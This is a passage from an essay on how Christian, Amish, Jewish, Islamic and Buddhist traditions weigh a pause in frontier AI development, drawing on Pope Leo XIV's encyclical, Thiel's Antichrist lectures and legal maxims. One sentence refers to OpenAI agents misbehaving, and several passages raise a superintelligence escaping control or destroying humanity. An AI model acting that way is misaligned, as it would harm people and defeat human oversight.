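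Virtue still matters once a rule exists. Under Finke's treaty or Amodei's law, officials would have to judge when it was safe to go ahead, which no rule can do for them. They would need the courage to keep a halt in place when companies and voters wanted it lifted, and to end it if the danger turned out to be small.

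## How have Christians argued about technological restraint?

Medieval Christian thinkers adopted much of Aristotle's account of temperance but added that human beings are God's creatures and should not try to be gods. Christians have never agreed on what that rules out. In the Bible, God objects to the Tower of Babel but also gives the craftsman Bezalel his skill.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026 and presented it in person ten days later. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches on a major subject. Leo addresses this one to Catholics, other Christians and "all men and women of goodwill" (Leo XIV 2026, §16), and bases his argument on two biblical stories.

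In the first, from Genesis (§7), people settle on a plain and start building a tower "with its top in the heavens" to make a name for themselves. They have one language, one technology and one direction, and they end up scattered and unable to understand each other. In the second (§8), Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, learns that the walls of Jerusalem are in ruins. He first fasts and prays, then inspects the damage in silence and gives each family a section of wall to rebuild.

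Both stories are about construction. Leo writes that the main choice is between these two ways of building, not "between a 'yes' or 'no' to technology" (§9). He grants that technology can heal, connect and educate, but he thinks that in practice no technology is neutral, because each one reflects the people who design, fund, regulate and use it (§9). He is troubled that private companies, often with more resources than governments, now direct innovation (§5). Solving every alignment problem would therefore answer only part of his objection, because a perfectly obedient AI system could still be a Babel if a few companies built it for profit and nobody else had a say.

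Leo also asks people to accept human limits and weakness "without considering them an error to be corrected" (§12). Big Technology's *The Pope Takes On AI* quotes a related passage where he says an error is a flaw for an algorithm but can be "a catalyst for profound change" for a person. On this view, weakness is part of how people come to depend on God and care for one another. Bostrom, by contrast, views ageing as a fatal illness. Cancer is also a human limit, and Leo plainly wants doctors to treat it, but paragraph 12 does not explain how to tell a limit people should accept from an illness they should cure.

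#### Does Leo ask for a pause?

Journalists have interpreted Pope Leo differently. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI* reported that he had urged governments to slow the development of AI systems. Big Technology interpreted him as arguing for slower adoption and suggesting that a pause need not be opposed to progress. According to Wysocki (2026), *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, an analysis for the Jesuit magazine America, he had talked about a pause long before the September debate. The difference between adoption and development matters because slower adoption would restrain schools, employers and hospitals, whereas slower development would restrain the laboratories.

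In the sentence The Straits Times quoted, Leo calls for more active political involvement, "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He doesn't specify there which activity should slow, by how much or until when. His call is closer to pacing than to a pause. It is closest to the AI employees' request for tools that would make pacing possible, because he too asks for the ability to slow things down.

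| What Leo asks | Of whom | Would it restrict the training of frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| To abandon "yet another Tower of Babel" | Everyone | Only where pride or profit drives the work |
| Political involvement capable of slowing things down | Politicians | If they chose to use it that way |
| Legal frameworks and independent oversight | Governments | Depends on the rules |
| Less intense competition | AI companies | Indirectly |
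| Restraint in using AI | The faithful | No |

So the encyclical allows for a pause but doesn't call for one. Pope Francis had used similar language in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. He wrote that nobody was suggesting a return to the Stone Age but that people needed to slow down and look at reality differently, and he did not propose a moratorium on any particular machine.

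Leo also explains why a pope leaves the details to others. He writes that Catholic social teaching offers principles, not "a repertoire of technical solutions" (§24), and that the Church does not claim a definitive opinion on many specific questions (§23). Catholics can therefore go further than he does. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional ban.

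The call to "disarm" AI is harder to interpret. Leo is partly talking about weapons, since he warned against letting AI make lethal decisions in war. But he also has a section on "the need to disarm words", so for him disarming can mean giving up hostility as well as weapons. Applied to the companies, the term fits his wish for less competition. It doesn't settle whether one side should disarm first, which is the question that troubles governments most.

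Brussels Signal (2026) reported that Leo had urged the faithful to "fast" from AI, though the official English text uses the milder "exercise restraint" (§140). A Christian fast is a kind of pause, because the person gives up something good for a set time and then returns to it. But a week without a chatbot affects the person fasting but not a training run. Nehemiah's fast is the better comparison for developers, because he stopped to pray and think before he started building, when he could still change his plans.

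#### The Vatican since September

After Amodei and Altman called for pacing, reporters asked Pope Leo about AI on his flight home from France on 28 September. *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (The Dialog, 2026) reports that he said he was not "in panic mode", but that the experts' concerns deserved to be taken seriously and were not "fake news". Trump had called such fears a hoax. Leo also warned that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, 2026).

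He also said that the Vatican had set up a commission on AI. Its first job was to coordinate Vatican City's own use of the technology, but people from many fields have approached it since the encyclical. Leo wants dialogue and study to ensure that AI "does not get to a point where it could destroy humanity". This was a more direct reference to extinction than the opening chapters of the encyclical, where he worried mostly about dehumanisation. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reported that he has also given AI scientists five considerations for the technology's future development, which suggests that he expects their work to continue.

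Two Catholic specialists, neither speaking for the Vatican, went a little further in *Experts* (Christian, 2026). Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a Catholic question-answering system, called the industry's warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist on the Vatican's working group on AI, said the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgement.

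Green's argument is a good reason to believe insiders about the danger, but not to let them decide what to do about it. When Leo presented the encyclical, one insider, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, told the audience that every frontier laboratory works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. The theologian Anna Rowlands asked how society could resist "distorting concentrations of power in the hands of the few", according to the US bishops' conference's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. The Vatican has usually answered by proposing legal regulation. Francis, for example, called for an international treaty to regulate AI, according to The Independent's *Pope Leo XIV flags AI impact on kids' intellectual and spiritual development*.

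### Evangelical positions

Protestants have no single authority like the pope, and their views range from Ellul's refusal of power to open enthusiasm. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders with access to the White House, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. They wanted rapid progress on tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, and did not want AI to slow down, but they opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They also suggested an advisory council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

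Their position resembles a conditional prohibition, since it rules out one kind of system and allows the rest. It appeals to people who want the medicines without the danger. But developers don't train separate "cure" and "control" models. A general-purpose model good enough to plan drug research may also be good enough to act on its own. The distinction works best for specialised systems such as AlphaFold.

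In 2026 the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents churches from about 40 American denominations, issued a policy statement on AI. Tim Higgins of The Wall Street Journal quotes its president, Walter Kim, as saying that AI raises social problems but also "the larger question of what does it mean to be human". Leo starts from the same question. The question bears on a pause only indirectly, because models that already exist could make people lose their sense of what is human.

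Some pastors fear AI but don't want to restrain it. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God" and connected it with the end of the world in the Book of Revelation. Yet he hopes AI will bring new cures, and he agrees with Trump that the United States shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. He told Higgins he isn't scared of what is coming because he expects to be among the Christians whom God takes to safety first. If catastrophe is part of God's plan, preventing it may seem less urgent than preparing people for it. Other Christians answer that nobody knows when the end will come, so they still have a duty to protect their neighbours.

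### How the Amish decide

The Amish have long experience of turning down useful machines. They descend from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Protestants who baptised only adults, rejected state churches and refused to bear arms. About 400,000 live in North America, in church districts of roughly 20 to 40 families.

Each district has a body of mostly unwritten rules about dress, worship, work and technology, called the Ordnung (German for "order"). A new device usually comes up for discussion because somebody has started using it. If nobody minds, it may spread. If people object, the bishop and ministers talk it over, and they may let the use continue while the neighbours watch what happens. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised men and women meet to affirm the Ordnung. If they disagree seriously, the district may put off communion until they have settled the matter.

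They ask what a machine would do to a community that depends on visiting, shared work and mutual help, and they often settle on a compromise. They rarely think the machine is evil.

| Technology | A common verdict | The effect that worries them |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | None in the house; a shared one in a shed | Calls replace visits and interrupt family life |
| Car | No owning or driving; riding with a hired driver is fine | Families scatter, and status depends on what they drive |
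| Mains electricity | No connection; batteries and diesel engines are fine | Television and other outside influences enter the home |
| Tractor | Engine power at the barn, horses in the field | Farms grow, and neighbours need each other less |

A trial can end in refusal, as it did with the telephone. Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early twentieth century. Around 1910, after disputes that people partly blamed on gossip over the line, the church there told them to remove the telephones. Amish people later shared telephones in outdoor sheds so that they could call a doctor or a customer.

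Other districts have decided differently. The Swartzentruber Amish, among the strictest groups, refuse indoor plumbing and milking machines, while a few settlements let farmers drive tractors in the fields. Such disagreements have sometimes split churches, but they also let one district see how a machine has changed another before deciding for itself.

This practice shows that people don't have to adopt whatever is efficient, and that a community can restrict a particular use without banning the technology. Illich wanted this kind of restriction, and Leo's "assessment of human and social impact" (§14) would require it. AI companies test whether a model is dangerous, but they have no comparable process in which a town tries the model for a year and then votes on whether to keep it.

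The Amish are a much weaker guide to a decision that binds everyone. Members accept the Ordnung as adults, and those who can't live with it may leave, though the church shuns people who break their baptismal vows. Nobody could leave a worldwide moratorium. Doing without a television also keeps its influence out of an Amish home, but doing without AI wouldn't save a family if a superintelligence killed humanity. And the Amish can try a technology such as the telephone because the church can still have it taken out. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, humanity wouldn't survive its first trial of a superintelligence.

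The Amish also rely on outsiders who have made other choices. They ride in hired cars and use modern hospitals, and other people serve in the armies and police forces that protect them. A country that gave up frontier AI might buy medicines from one that hadn't, but if the whole world gave it up, there would be no such country to buy from. Because the Amish refuse to use force, their example supports people who restrain themselves, such as an engineer who resigns, more easily than a government that sends inspectors into data centres.

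### Christian arguments for building

In Genesis, God tells the first humans to fill the earth and subdue it. Many Christians conclude that inventing things is part of what God made people for. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that humanity lost its innocence and its power over nature in the Fall, and that religion could partly restore the innocence and the arts and sciences could partly restore the power. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), Pope John Paul II taught that people share in the Creator's activity through their work.

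The point seems sharper in Jesus's parable of the talents, in which a master leaves money with his servants. Two trade with it and double it, while a third buries his share out of fear, and the master punishes him. Leo draws on this story when he calls scientific discoveries "talents entrusted to humanity so that they may bear fruit" (§9).

Advocates of restraint can answer from the same texts. In the next chapter of Genesis, Adam is to keep the garden as well as till it, and keeping it means looking after it. Bezalel built a sanctuary to instructions that fixed its measurements in cubits, so even inspired work had limits. The fearful servant risked only money, while a developer of superintelligence risks other people's lives. The parable is a real difficulty for permanent renunciation, which buries the talent, but it is less of one for a pause, unless the pause lasts so long that the talent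 is never used.

#### The duty to heal

Jesus healed people even on the Sabbath, the weekly day of rest, and asked his critics whether the law allowed people to save life or to kill on that day. Christians have run hospitals since the fourth century. For someone in this tradition, the earlier illustration's figure of 31 million deaths from a year's delay would be a serious objection to a pause.

Catholic moral theologians have a test for acts with both good and bad results, called the doctrine of double effect. Such an act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

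1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person does not intend the bad result.
3. The bad result is not the means of achieving the good one.
4. The good is important enough to justify the bad.

A pause meets the first three conditions. Its supporters foresee that some patients will die waiting, but they don't intend those deaths, and the deaths are not what makes AI safer. On this account, Andreessen is wrong to call delay a form of murder. But continuing development seems to meet the same three conditions, since no developer intends a catastrophe and a catastrophe is not the means of curing cancer. Whether either choice is justified then depends on the fourth condition, and therefore on how much a year's work would lower the risk.

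A supporter of a pause might reply that continuing fails the first condition, because it is unjust to expose people to a grave danger they haven't accepted. But patients haven't accepted the delay a pause would cause either, so the reply works only for those who think that endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them, as most Christian moralists do in ordinary cases.

Another question is how much healing the duty covers. In *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), a group of mainly American evangelicals welcomed medical AI as a gift of God's grace, but denied that death and disease can ultimately be eliminated apart from Christ. Christians who agree have a strong reason to want cures soon, but much less reason to hurry for the sake of the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom's case for an early launch relies heavily on.

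### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and armies. In 2025 he made a religious argument against restraint in a New York Times interview with the columnist Ross Douthat and in four lectures in San Francisco. His subject was the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule the world before it ends. His argument is roughly as follows.

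1. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI could destroy civilisation.
2. People who are frightened enough will trade freedom for protection.
3. Only a world government could reliably hold such technologies back.
4. A world government that powerful would be a tyranny with no outside to escape to.
5. Constant talk of catastrophe therefore prepares the way for the Antichrist, who will promise "peace and safety", a phrase from one of Paul's letters.

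The Washington Post reported that Peter Thiel named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the kind of people he had in mind. He doesn't deny that the technologies are dangerous. He wants a narrow path between destruction and a world state, and he thinks people watch for only one of the two.

The third step of Thiel's argument is the weakest. Governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere without creating a world state, and for now a handful of them could control the supply of advanced chips. His worry becomes more reasonable as training grows more efficient, because finding smaller hidden clusters would take much more surveillance. His argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years.

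The fourth step applies to AI companies too. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might not need anyone's consent to rule, so fear of unlimited power is as much a reason to slow the AI race as to distrust the people who would stop it. Douthat put a version of this to Thiel, asking whether the Antichrist wouldn't find the kind of surveillance and military technology Thiel invests in more useful than a safety regulator.

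Thiel's theology is also open to challenge. In the Bible, the word "antichrist" appears only in the letters of John, where it describes people who deny Christ. Thiel, like many Christians before him, connects it with figures from Paul's letters and Revelation. Also, not all Christians regard global authority as sinister. Pope John XXIII in 1963 and Benedict XVI in 2009 both called for a world political authority, provided that it was limited by law and left smaller bodies to handle whatever they could themselves. Catholics call the second condition subsidiarity, and Leo illustrates it with the sections of Nehemiah's wall (§13).

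However, the story of Babel gives Thiel some support. Leo condemns its builders for having one language and one direction. That criticism applies to a small group of companies racing towards the same goal, but it would also apply to a single office that approved every AI model on earth. An agreement between independent governments would be more like Nehemiah's wall, with each government responsible for its own section, though a gap in any section would expose all the others.

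## How do Jewish and Islamic law weigh a useful but dangerous technology?

Jews and Muslims tell some of the same stories about human pride that Christians do, but many of them first ask whether religious law allows a new technology. Rabbis and Muslim jurists answer by reasoning from scripture and earlier rulings. Neither religion has a central authority like the pope to settle disputes, so respected scholars can disagree for centuries. Most of what they have published about AI concerns how believers should use it. Any suggestion that their principles favour or oppose a pause in training is an inference, not a published ruling.

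### The parapet and the vicious dog

Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so that nobody falls off. People in ancient Israel worked and slept on their flat roofs. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, required the parapet to be at least ten handbreadths high (about 80 centimetres) and strong enough to lean on. He extended the duty to every hazard that could kill someone, such as an open well. Owners have to act before anyone gets hurt, but they can still build. Applied to AI, this duty supports Amodei's rule that safeguards must keep up with capabilities.

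The Talmud, a record of rabbinic debate completed around the sixth century, draws a stricter rule from the same verse. Rabbi Nathan taught that nobody may keep a vicious dog or a rickety ladder at home. The rabbis also argued about an ox that had gored repeatedly. Rabbi Judah thought its owner could guard it well enough, while Rabbi Eliezer said the only adequate safeguard was to slaughter it. Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about superintelligence in much the same way. The verse can't settle their argument, which is about whether anyone can make such a system safe.

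Rabbis have already applied the law of the ox to AI, though their question was who pays for damage. Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a set of study texts, discusses whether the owner, manufacturer or designer should be liable when a self-driving car fails. Rabbi Daniel Nevins, who wrote the American Conservative movement's 2019 legal opinion on AI, pointed out in The Jewish Chronicle's *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars* that an owner owes more if the ox has done harm before. By that reasoning, OpenAI had less excuse for its agents' misbehaviour in September than in July. Nevins also wants a human involved whenever a life is at stake, because people can feel responsible for their mistakes.

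Jewish law permits some risks that people commonly take, on the Talmudic principle that "God protects the simple". In 1964 Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, cited this principle when he declined to prohibit smoking. Other authorities later prohibited it as the medical evidence mounted. In eighteenth-century Prague, Ezekiel Landau allowed people to face danger to earn a living but not to hunt for sport. These rulings give little support to a company that endangers everyone else, because smokers and hunters mainly endanger themselves.

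### A fence around the law

The Mishnah, the rabbinic law code at the core of the Talmud, advises Jews to "make a fence around the Torah." A fence is an extra rule that keeps people well away from breaking a more important one. For example, the law allows Jews to recite the evening Shema, a central prayer, until dawn, but the sages told them to finish by midnight so they wouldn't fall asleep and miss it. The low compute cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty works the same way. It keeps developers well away from models that might end the world, even though nobody believes that a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations would do so.

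The rabbis also held that a court shouldn't impose a fence that most of the community can't bear, and they told a story about what happens when people mistake a fence for the law itself. God forbade Adam and Eve to eat from the tree of knowledge, but Eve believed that even touching it would kill her. The serpent pushed her against the tree, nothing happened, and she concluded that eating was safe too. A compute cap could lose credibility in the same way, because developers have already used about 1,000 times as much compute as the proposed limit allows without causing the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

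Rabbi Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis referred to the same tree in April 2026, when he addressed religious leaders and representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), he warned that "knowledge without guardrails" can be very dangerous, which is an argument for safeguards rather than for permanently giving up the technology.

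### Saving life

In Jewish law, the duty to save life, *pikuach nefesh*, overrides nearly every other commandment, including the Sabbath, but not the bans on murder, idolatry and certain sexual acts. Leviticus also forbids standing idly by while a neighbour's life is in danger. People can cite the duty to save life against a pause if they expect AI to cure cancer, or in favour of one if they expect it to kill people.

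Rabbis have had to decide how far the duty to save life reaches. Doctors in London asked Landau whether they could dissect a patient who had died after an operation, to learn how to treat later patients better. He ruled that saving life could override the respect due to the body only if a patient who might benefit was "before us". Otherwise, he reasoned, people could break the Sabbath every week to prepare medicines that somebody might need. Cancer patients are before us, but a cure that might come from a model nobody has trained is much more hypothetical. The victims of a future superintelligence are hypothetical too. But Landau's ruling only limits when saving life can override another law, so it doesn't forbid taking precautions for people in the future.

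Jewish law also has a precedent for Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery. The Talmud allows a patient who is sure to die soon to try a dangerous treatment. It cites four lepers in the Second Book of Kings who were starving outside a besieged city and walked into the enemy camp, because they would die anyway if they stayed. Feinstein and others generally applied this to patients with less than about a year to live. The average person has about 40 years left, so the permission would not cover a gamble with everyone's life. It might cover a dying patient who volunteered for an experimental drug.

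### The Sabbath as a regular stop

Every week observant Jews stop making things for about 25 hours. The Mishnah lists 39 kinds of work forbidden on the Sabbath, including sowing, weaving, writing and lighting a fire. The rule depends on whether an act makes or changes something, not on how tiring it is, so a person may drag a heavy chair across a room but may not write two letters of the alphabet.

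In *The Sabbath* (1951), the Polish-born American rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel argued that technology gives people power over space, which they fill with things, while the Sabbath, which he called a "palace in time", teaches them to value time. He hoped people could gain "some degree of independence" from technology without abandoning it, and reminded readers that working for six days is also a biblical command. Nevins similarly wonders what the Sabbath would lose if people used a coffee-maker that recognises each member of a household and prepares their favourite drink, even if Jewish law allowed it.

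The Sabbath differs from most proposals for a pause because it doesn't depend on any particular danger. It starts on a fixed day and ends at nightfall whether or not the work is finished, so nobody has to prove anything to start or end it. It also covers servants and farm animals. An AI laboratory that stopped one day in seven would lose 52 days a year, more than the six weeks by which Anthropic has delayed its next model, but its safety research would stop on those days too.

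The Sabbath also restrains people more than machines. The ancient school of Hillel, whose view prevailed, let a person soak dye or set a trap on Friday and leave it working through the Sabbath. By that logic, a training run started on Friday afternoon could continue until Saturday night. A useful pause in AI development would instead have to stop the machines while people kept studying them.

The Bible also requires a longer stop every seventh year, when farmers leave the land unplanted and lenders cancel debts. As the year approached, people refused to lend to the poor, so Hillel introduced a document that transferred debts to a court and kept them collectable. Developers who knew the date of a pause might similarly rush to finish their largest training runs beforehand. The seventh year has remained part of Jewish law for more than two thousand years, but partly because the law allows exceptions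 like Hillel's.

### What people learn from the golem

A golem is an artificial man in Jewish legend, usually made of clay and brought to life with sacred letters. The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025) translates the short Talmudic story behind the legend. Rava, a Babylonian sage, creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who talks to him and gets no answer. Zeira tells the creature to return to dust. Next, two other sages create a calf every week and eat it. Neither the man nor the calf does any harm, and the Talmud doesn't criticise anyone for making them.

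Later golem stories are darker. In the eighteenth century, Jacob Emden recorded his father's story of Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, whose golem kept growing until the rabbi feared it would consume the world. He destroyed it but was injured and disfigured in the process. The Jewish Press's *Grappling with the AI Golem* (2026) retells this as a warning to agree on a Jewish ethic of AI before the technology is too big to contain. The author wants rules for using AI and thinks a complete ban wouldn't work in the Modern Orthodox community.

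A story collected in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence* bears more directly on whether people can stop. The prophet Jeremiah rebukes the sage Ben Sira for making a golem. Ben Sira answers that it already exists and asks what he can do. Jeremiah tells him to combine the letters he used in reverse order, and the golem returns to dust. People who call advanced AI inevitable sound like Ben Sira. But Jeremiah's remedy works only because Ben Sira has a single golem and knows exactly how he made it. Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. In a medieval version, Jeremiah concludes that people should study such methods but not practise them. Amodei would object that researchers have to build AI systems to learn how to control them.

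In the best-known tales, Judah Loew, the Maharal of Prague, makes a golem to protect Jews from attack. The tales were first printed in the nineteenth century, long after his death. The National Library of Israel notes that some storytellers make the golem a hero and others a murderous villain. A Jew who thinks of the golem as a rescuer might want to build AI for defence. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* recounts that Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, spoke on 17 June 1965 at the dedication of a new computer in Rehovot named after the golem. He ended by telling the machine and its maker to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

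### What rabbis have said about AI

The strictest rules have come from Haredi Jews, who closely follow religious law and keep their distance from secular culture. On 4 January 2026, the leaders of more than a dozen yeshivas (religious academies) and elders of four Hasidic dynasties met in Lakewood, New Jersey. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that they planned a communal fast and ways to block AI on their followers' phones. They feared that chatbots would make people worse at living with one another and would replace the effort of studying Torah, an effort they consider holy in itself. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in February senior rabbis of the Gur dynasty forbade any interaction with AI systems, which they called "the evil inclination of our generation". In May a leader of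 the Satmar Hasidim condemned AI altogether.

None of these measures would stop a training run, and they may not even stop Haredi Jews from using AI. In 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled a baseball stadium to hear their leaders denounce the internet. The leaders had wanted a total ban but soon settled for filters, according to Ayala Fader, an anthropologist whom Keene interviewed. Many Haredi families now earn their living online.

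Other Orthodox rabbis are friendlier to the technology. Goldberg (2026), in *The Pope, the President, and the Jewish View of AI*, recommends a "careful embrace" with clear guardrails. Student (2026), in *The AI Age Is Today's Iron Age*, compares AI to iron. According to the rabbis, the Bible's first metalworker used iron to make weapons, but it is also good for ploughs. Goldschmidt, who heads the Conference of European Rabbis, says in *The creeping dangers of AI* that people needn't be afraid. He draws on the twentieth-century thinker Joseph B. Soloveitchik, who saw mastering nature as a religious task. Goldschmidt's argument works well for medical AI but is weaker for superintelligence, which might leave people with nothing to master.

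Ruttenberg (2026), in *A Jewish Case for AI work exemptions*, argues that Jewish employees may have religious grounds to refuse to use AI at work. She says she isn't calling for a total ban and that society ultimately needs regulation. Hollander (2026), in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, comes closest to discussing frontier development. He thinks Jews have spent too long discussing what makes humans special and should be working out how to make AI safe, especially after the Hugging Face attack. The text scholar Sara Wolkenfeld told Jewish Insider that it isn't clear "whose job it is to think about this".

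### Islamic rules about harm and benefit

"No harm and no reciprocating harm" is a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that jurists turned into a general rule. In a related story that illustrates the rule, a man owned a palm tree in someone else's garden, and his visits to it disturbed the family. Muhammad asked him to sell the tree, exchange it or give it away. When he refused all three, Muhammad told the garden's owner to uproot it. Muhammad overrode the man's property right only after milder remedies had failed. By analogy, a government might offer a developer compensation or a slower schedule before it closed a project.

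The second half of the saying forbids answering one harm with another. Jurists added that nobody may remove a harm by causing one just like it, and that people should choose the lesser harm when some harm is unavoidable. A pause would fail that test if it let a more reckless rival build the same system. Applying the rule to a pause therefore requires the same predictions about rivals as the game theory did.

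Another maxim holds that averting harm comes before securing benefit. The Ottoman Empire included it in its civil code in the 1870s. Jurists often connect it with the Quran's verdict that wine and gambling have some benefits but do more harm (2:219). Read literally, the maxim would stop AI over even a small danger. But the thirteenth-century jurist Ibn Abd al-Salam taught that people should pursue a benefit that clearly outweighs the harm. On his reading, the maxim matters most when benefit and harm are nearly equal.

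Jurists also "block the means", which is to forbid something harmless in itself because it leads to harm. The Quran tells Muslims not to insult other people's gods, in case those people insult God in return (6:108). Al-Qarafi, a jurist in thirteenth-century Cairo, wrote that nobody may dig a well in a public road, because someone is likely to fall in, but people may grow grapes, even though somebody might turn them into wine. Between these he placed cases on which jurists disagree. Yudkowsky would compare a large training run to the well, while LeCun would probably compare it to the grapes. Al-Qarafi added that the means to something obligatory are obligatory too, so a Muslim who believes that only frontier AI can cure a disease could use the same reasoning against a pause. Other jurists blocked the means only sparingly, and Ibn Hazm of Córdoba rejected the principle.

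On the other side, many Islamic jurists presume that things are permitted until someone shows otherwise, based on a Qur'anic verse saying that God created everything on earth for people (2:29). This presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to forbid a technology, unlike the strictest versions of the precautionary principle. Some jurists, however, applied it only to useful things and presumed that harmful ones were forbidden.

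In Islamic law, public benefit, or *maslaha*, can justify a rule that no text mentions. The theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) defined it as protecting religion, life, intellect, family line and property. He let it override other duties only under strict conditions. If an enemy army advanced behind Muslim captives, defenders could shoot at the captives only if doing so was necessary and certain to work, and the whole community would otherwise perish. Passengers on a sinking boat couldn't throw one person overboard to save the rest, because the people on the boat were not the whole community.

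By al-Ghazali's standard, the hope of curing most diseases would not justify a serious risk to everyone's life, since the cures are uncertain and humanity can survive without them. The standard would also make it hard to justify bombing a data centre to enforce a halt, unless Yudkowsky's prediction were certain. Maliki jurists accepted less pressing public benefits as justification, so their approach might give governments more room both to support AI and to restrict it.

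Many Muslims also describe humans as stewards of the earth. In the Quran, when God announces that he will place a *khalifa* there, the angels ask whether he means to appoint someone who will cause corruption and shed blood (2:30). Classical commentators disagreed about whether *khalifa* means God's deputy or simply a successor to earlier creatures. Elsewhere, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear, but humanity accepts it (33:72). A steward has to look after the earth and make it flourish, so stewardship can support careful development at least as easily as a halt.

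### Muslim rulings on AI

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from across the Muslim world, discussed AI in Doha in May 2025. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits developing and using AI by default, subject to six conditions. AI must have a lawful purpose, bring benefit and prevent harm, and respect religious beliefs. It must also protect information and rights, pose no threat to individual, social or national security, and be honest and transparent.

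The Academy didn't mention a pause, but both sides could use its resolution. A developer could say that the default is permission, and a supporter of a pause could answer that a system which might escape human control threatens everyone's security, so nobody may build it until that danger is gone. The Academy didn't specify who judges whether a system meets the conditions or how likely a threat must be to count.

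Governments in Muslim countries have mostly taken the default as encouragement. In March 2025, 53 of them approved ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), a set of ethical guidelines drawn up with Saudi Arabia's AI authority. Qatar's religious affairs ministry runs a chatbot that searches more than 400,000 checked religious opinions and passes difficult questions to human scholars, according to IslamOnline's *Katara Tech Forum 2026* (2026). But iAfrica's *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta Bans Use of AI Tools Like ChatGPT* reports that Egypt's official religious-law body has ruled that Muslims may not rely entirely on AI to interpret the Quran. That body worries about false teaching and offers its own app for religious questions.

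The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026) draws a deeper objection from Islamic philosophy. AI has neither intention nor moral responsibility, so people who treat it as an authority on truth invert the proper order of knowledge. Like the Haredi rabbis' worry about Torah study, this objection concerns how people use chatbots, not the training of new models. The Academy plans to study whether AI can have legal personality, but a study of what counts as a threat to security would be more useful to anyone considering a pause.

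## What do Buddhist, Daoist and Indian traditions say about holding back?

Buddhist, Daoist and Hindu teachers more often begin with the mind of the person acting, while rabbis and Muslim jurists usually begin with whether the act is allowed. Starting from the mind can lead to very different advice about a dangerous AI system. A teacher might tell people not to build it, to build it for better reasons, or to discipline their own desires whatever anybody builds, and only the first of these clearly calls for stopping a training run.

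### Craving and intention in Buddhism

The Buddha, who taught in northern India around the fifth century BCE, traced suffering to craving, the wanting that makes people cling to pleasure or existence. He didn't condemn every wish. He told his monks to nurse one another through illness, so a scientist is not at fault for wanting to cure a disease. Bostrom's hope of a 1,400-year life is harder to reconcile with Buddhism, which holds that a person who clings to life will suffer when it ends, however late.

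In an early discourse, the Buddha says that by karma, or action, he means intention. Two companies that train identical models could therefore be doing morally different things if one acts from greed and the other from compassion. But good intentions do not fully excuse a developer who avoids looking at the danger, because Buddhists count this kind of delusion, along with greed and hatred, as a root of harmful action. In another discourse, the Buddha tells his son Rahula to ask before, during and after an act whether it harms anyone, and to stop midway if it does. This is good advice for a training run if the harm shows before the run ends.

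The first precept for lay Buddhists is non-harming, and right livelihood applies it to earning a living. One discourse lists five trades to avoid: weapons, living beings, meat, intoxicants and poisons. This is about as near as early Buddhist teaching comes to telling people not to build something. The list would rule out designing AI weapons. It probably wouldn't rule out training general-purpose models, unless those models cloud people's minds as intoxicants do. If one engineer refuses the work, somebody else can still do it.

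The Middle Way is the path between indulging the senses and the harsh self-denial the Buddha had tried and given up. It doesn't call for compromise on every question, so it gives no particular reason to prefer developing AI at half speed to halting development. Peter Hershock, a philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, applies the Middle Way to how people use technology. In *Peter Hershock*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he discussed the problems of both "digital hedonism" and "digital asceticism".

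### Hershock on attention

Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, argues that earlier machines passively carried out human wishes, while AI actively amplifies them, along with the conflicts among them. Online services profit from holding people's attention, and they also collect data on what people want, which lets them shape what people will want next. Hershock thinks people who can't direct their attention can't freely form intentions either, which makes choice hard to tell from compulsion. This is a grave loss for a Buddhist, who believes that intentions shape a person's whole life. In an earlier article, Hershock (2021) called the process the "colonization of consciousness".

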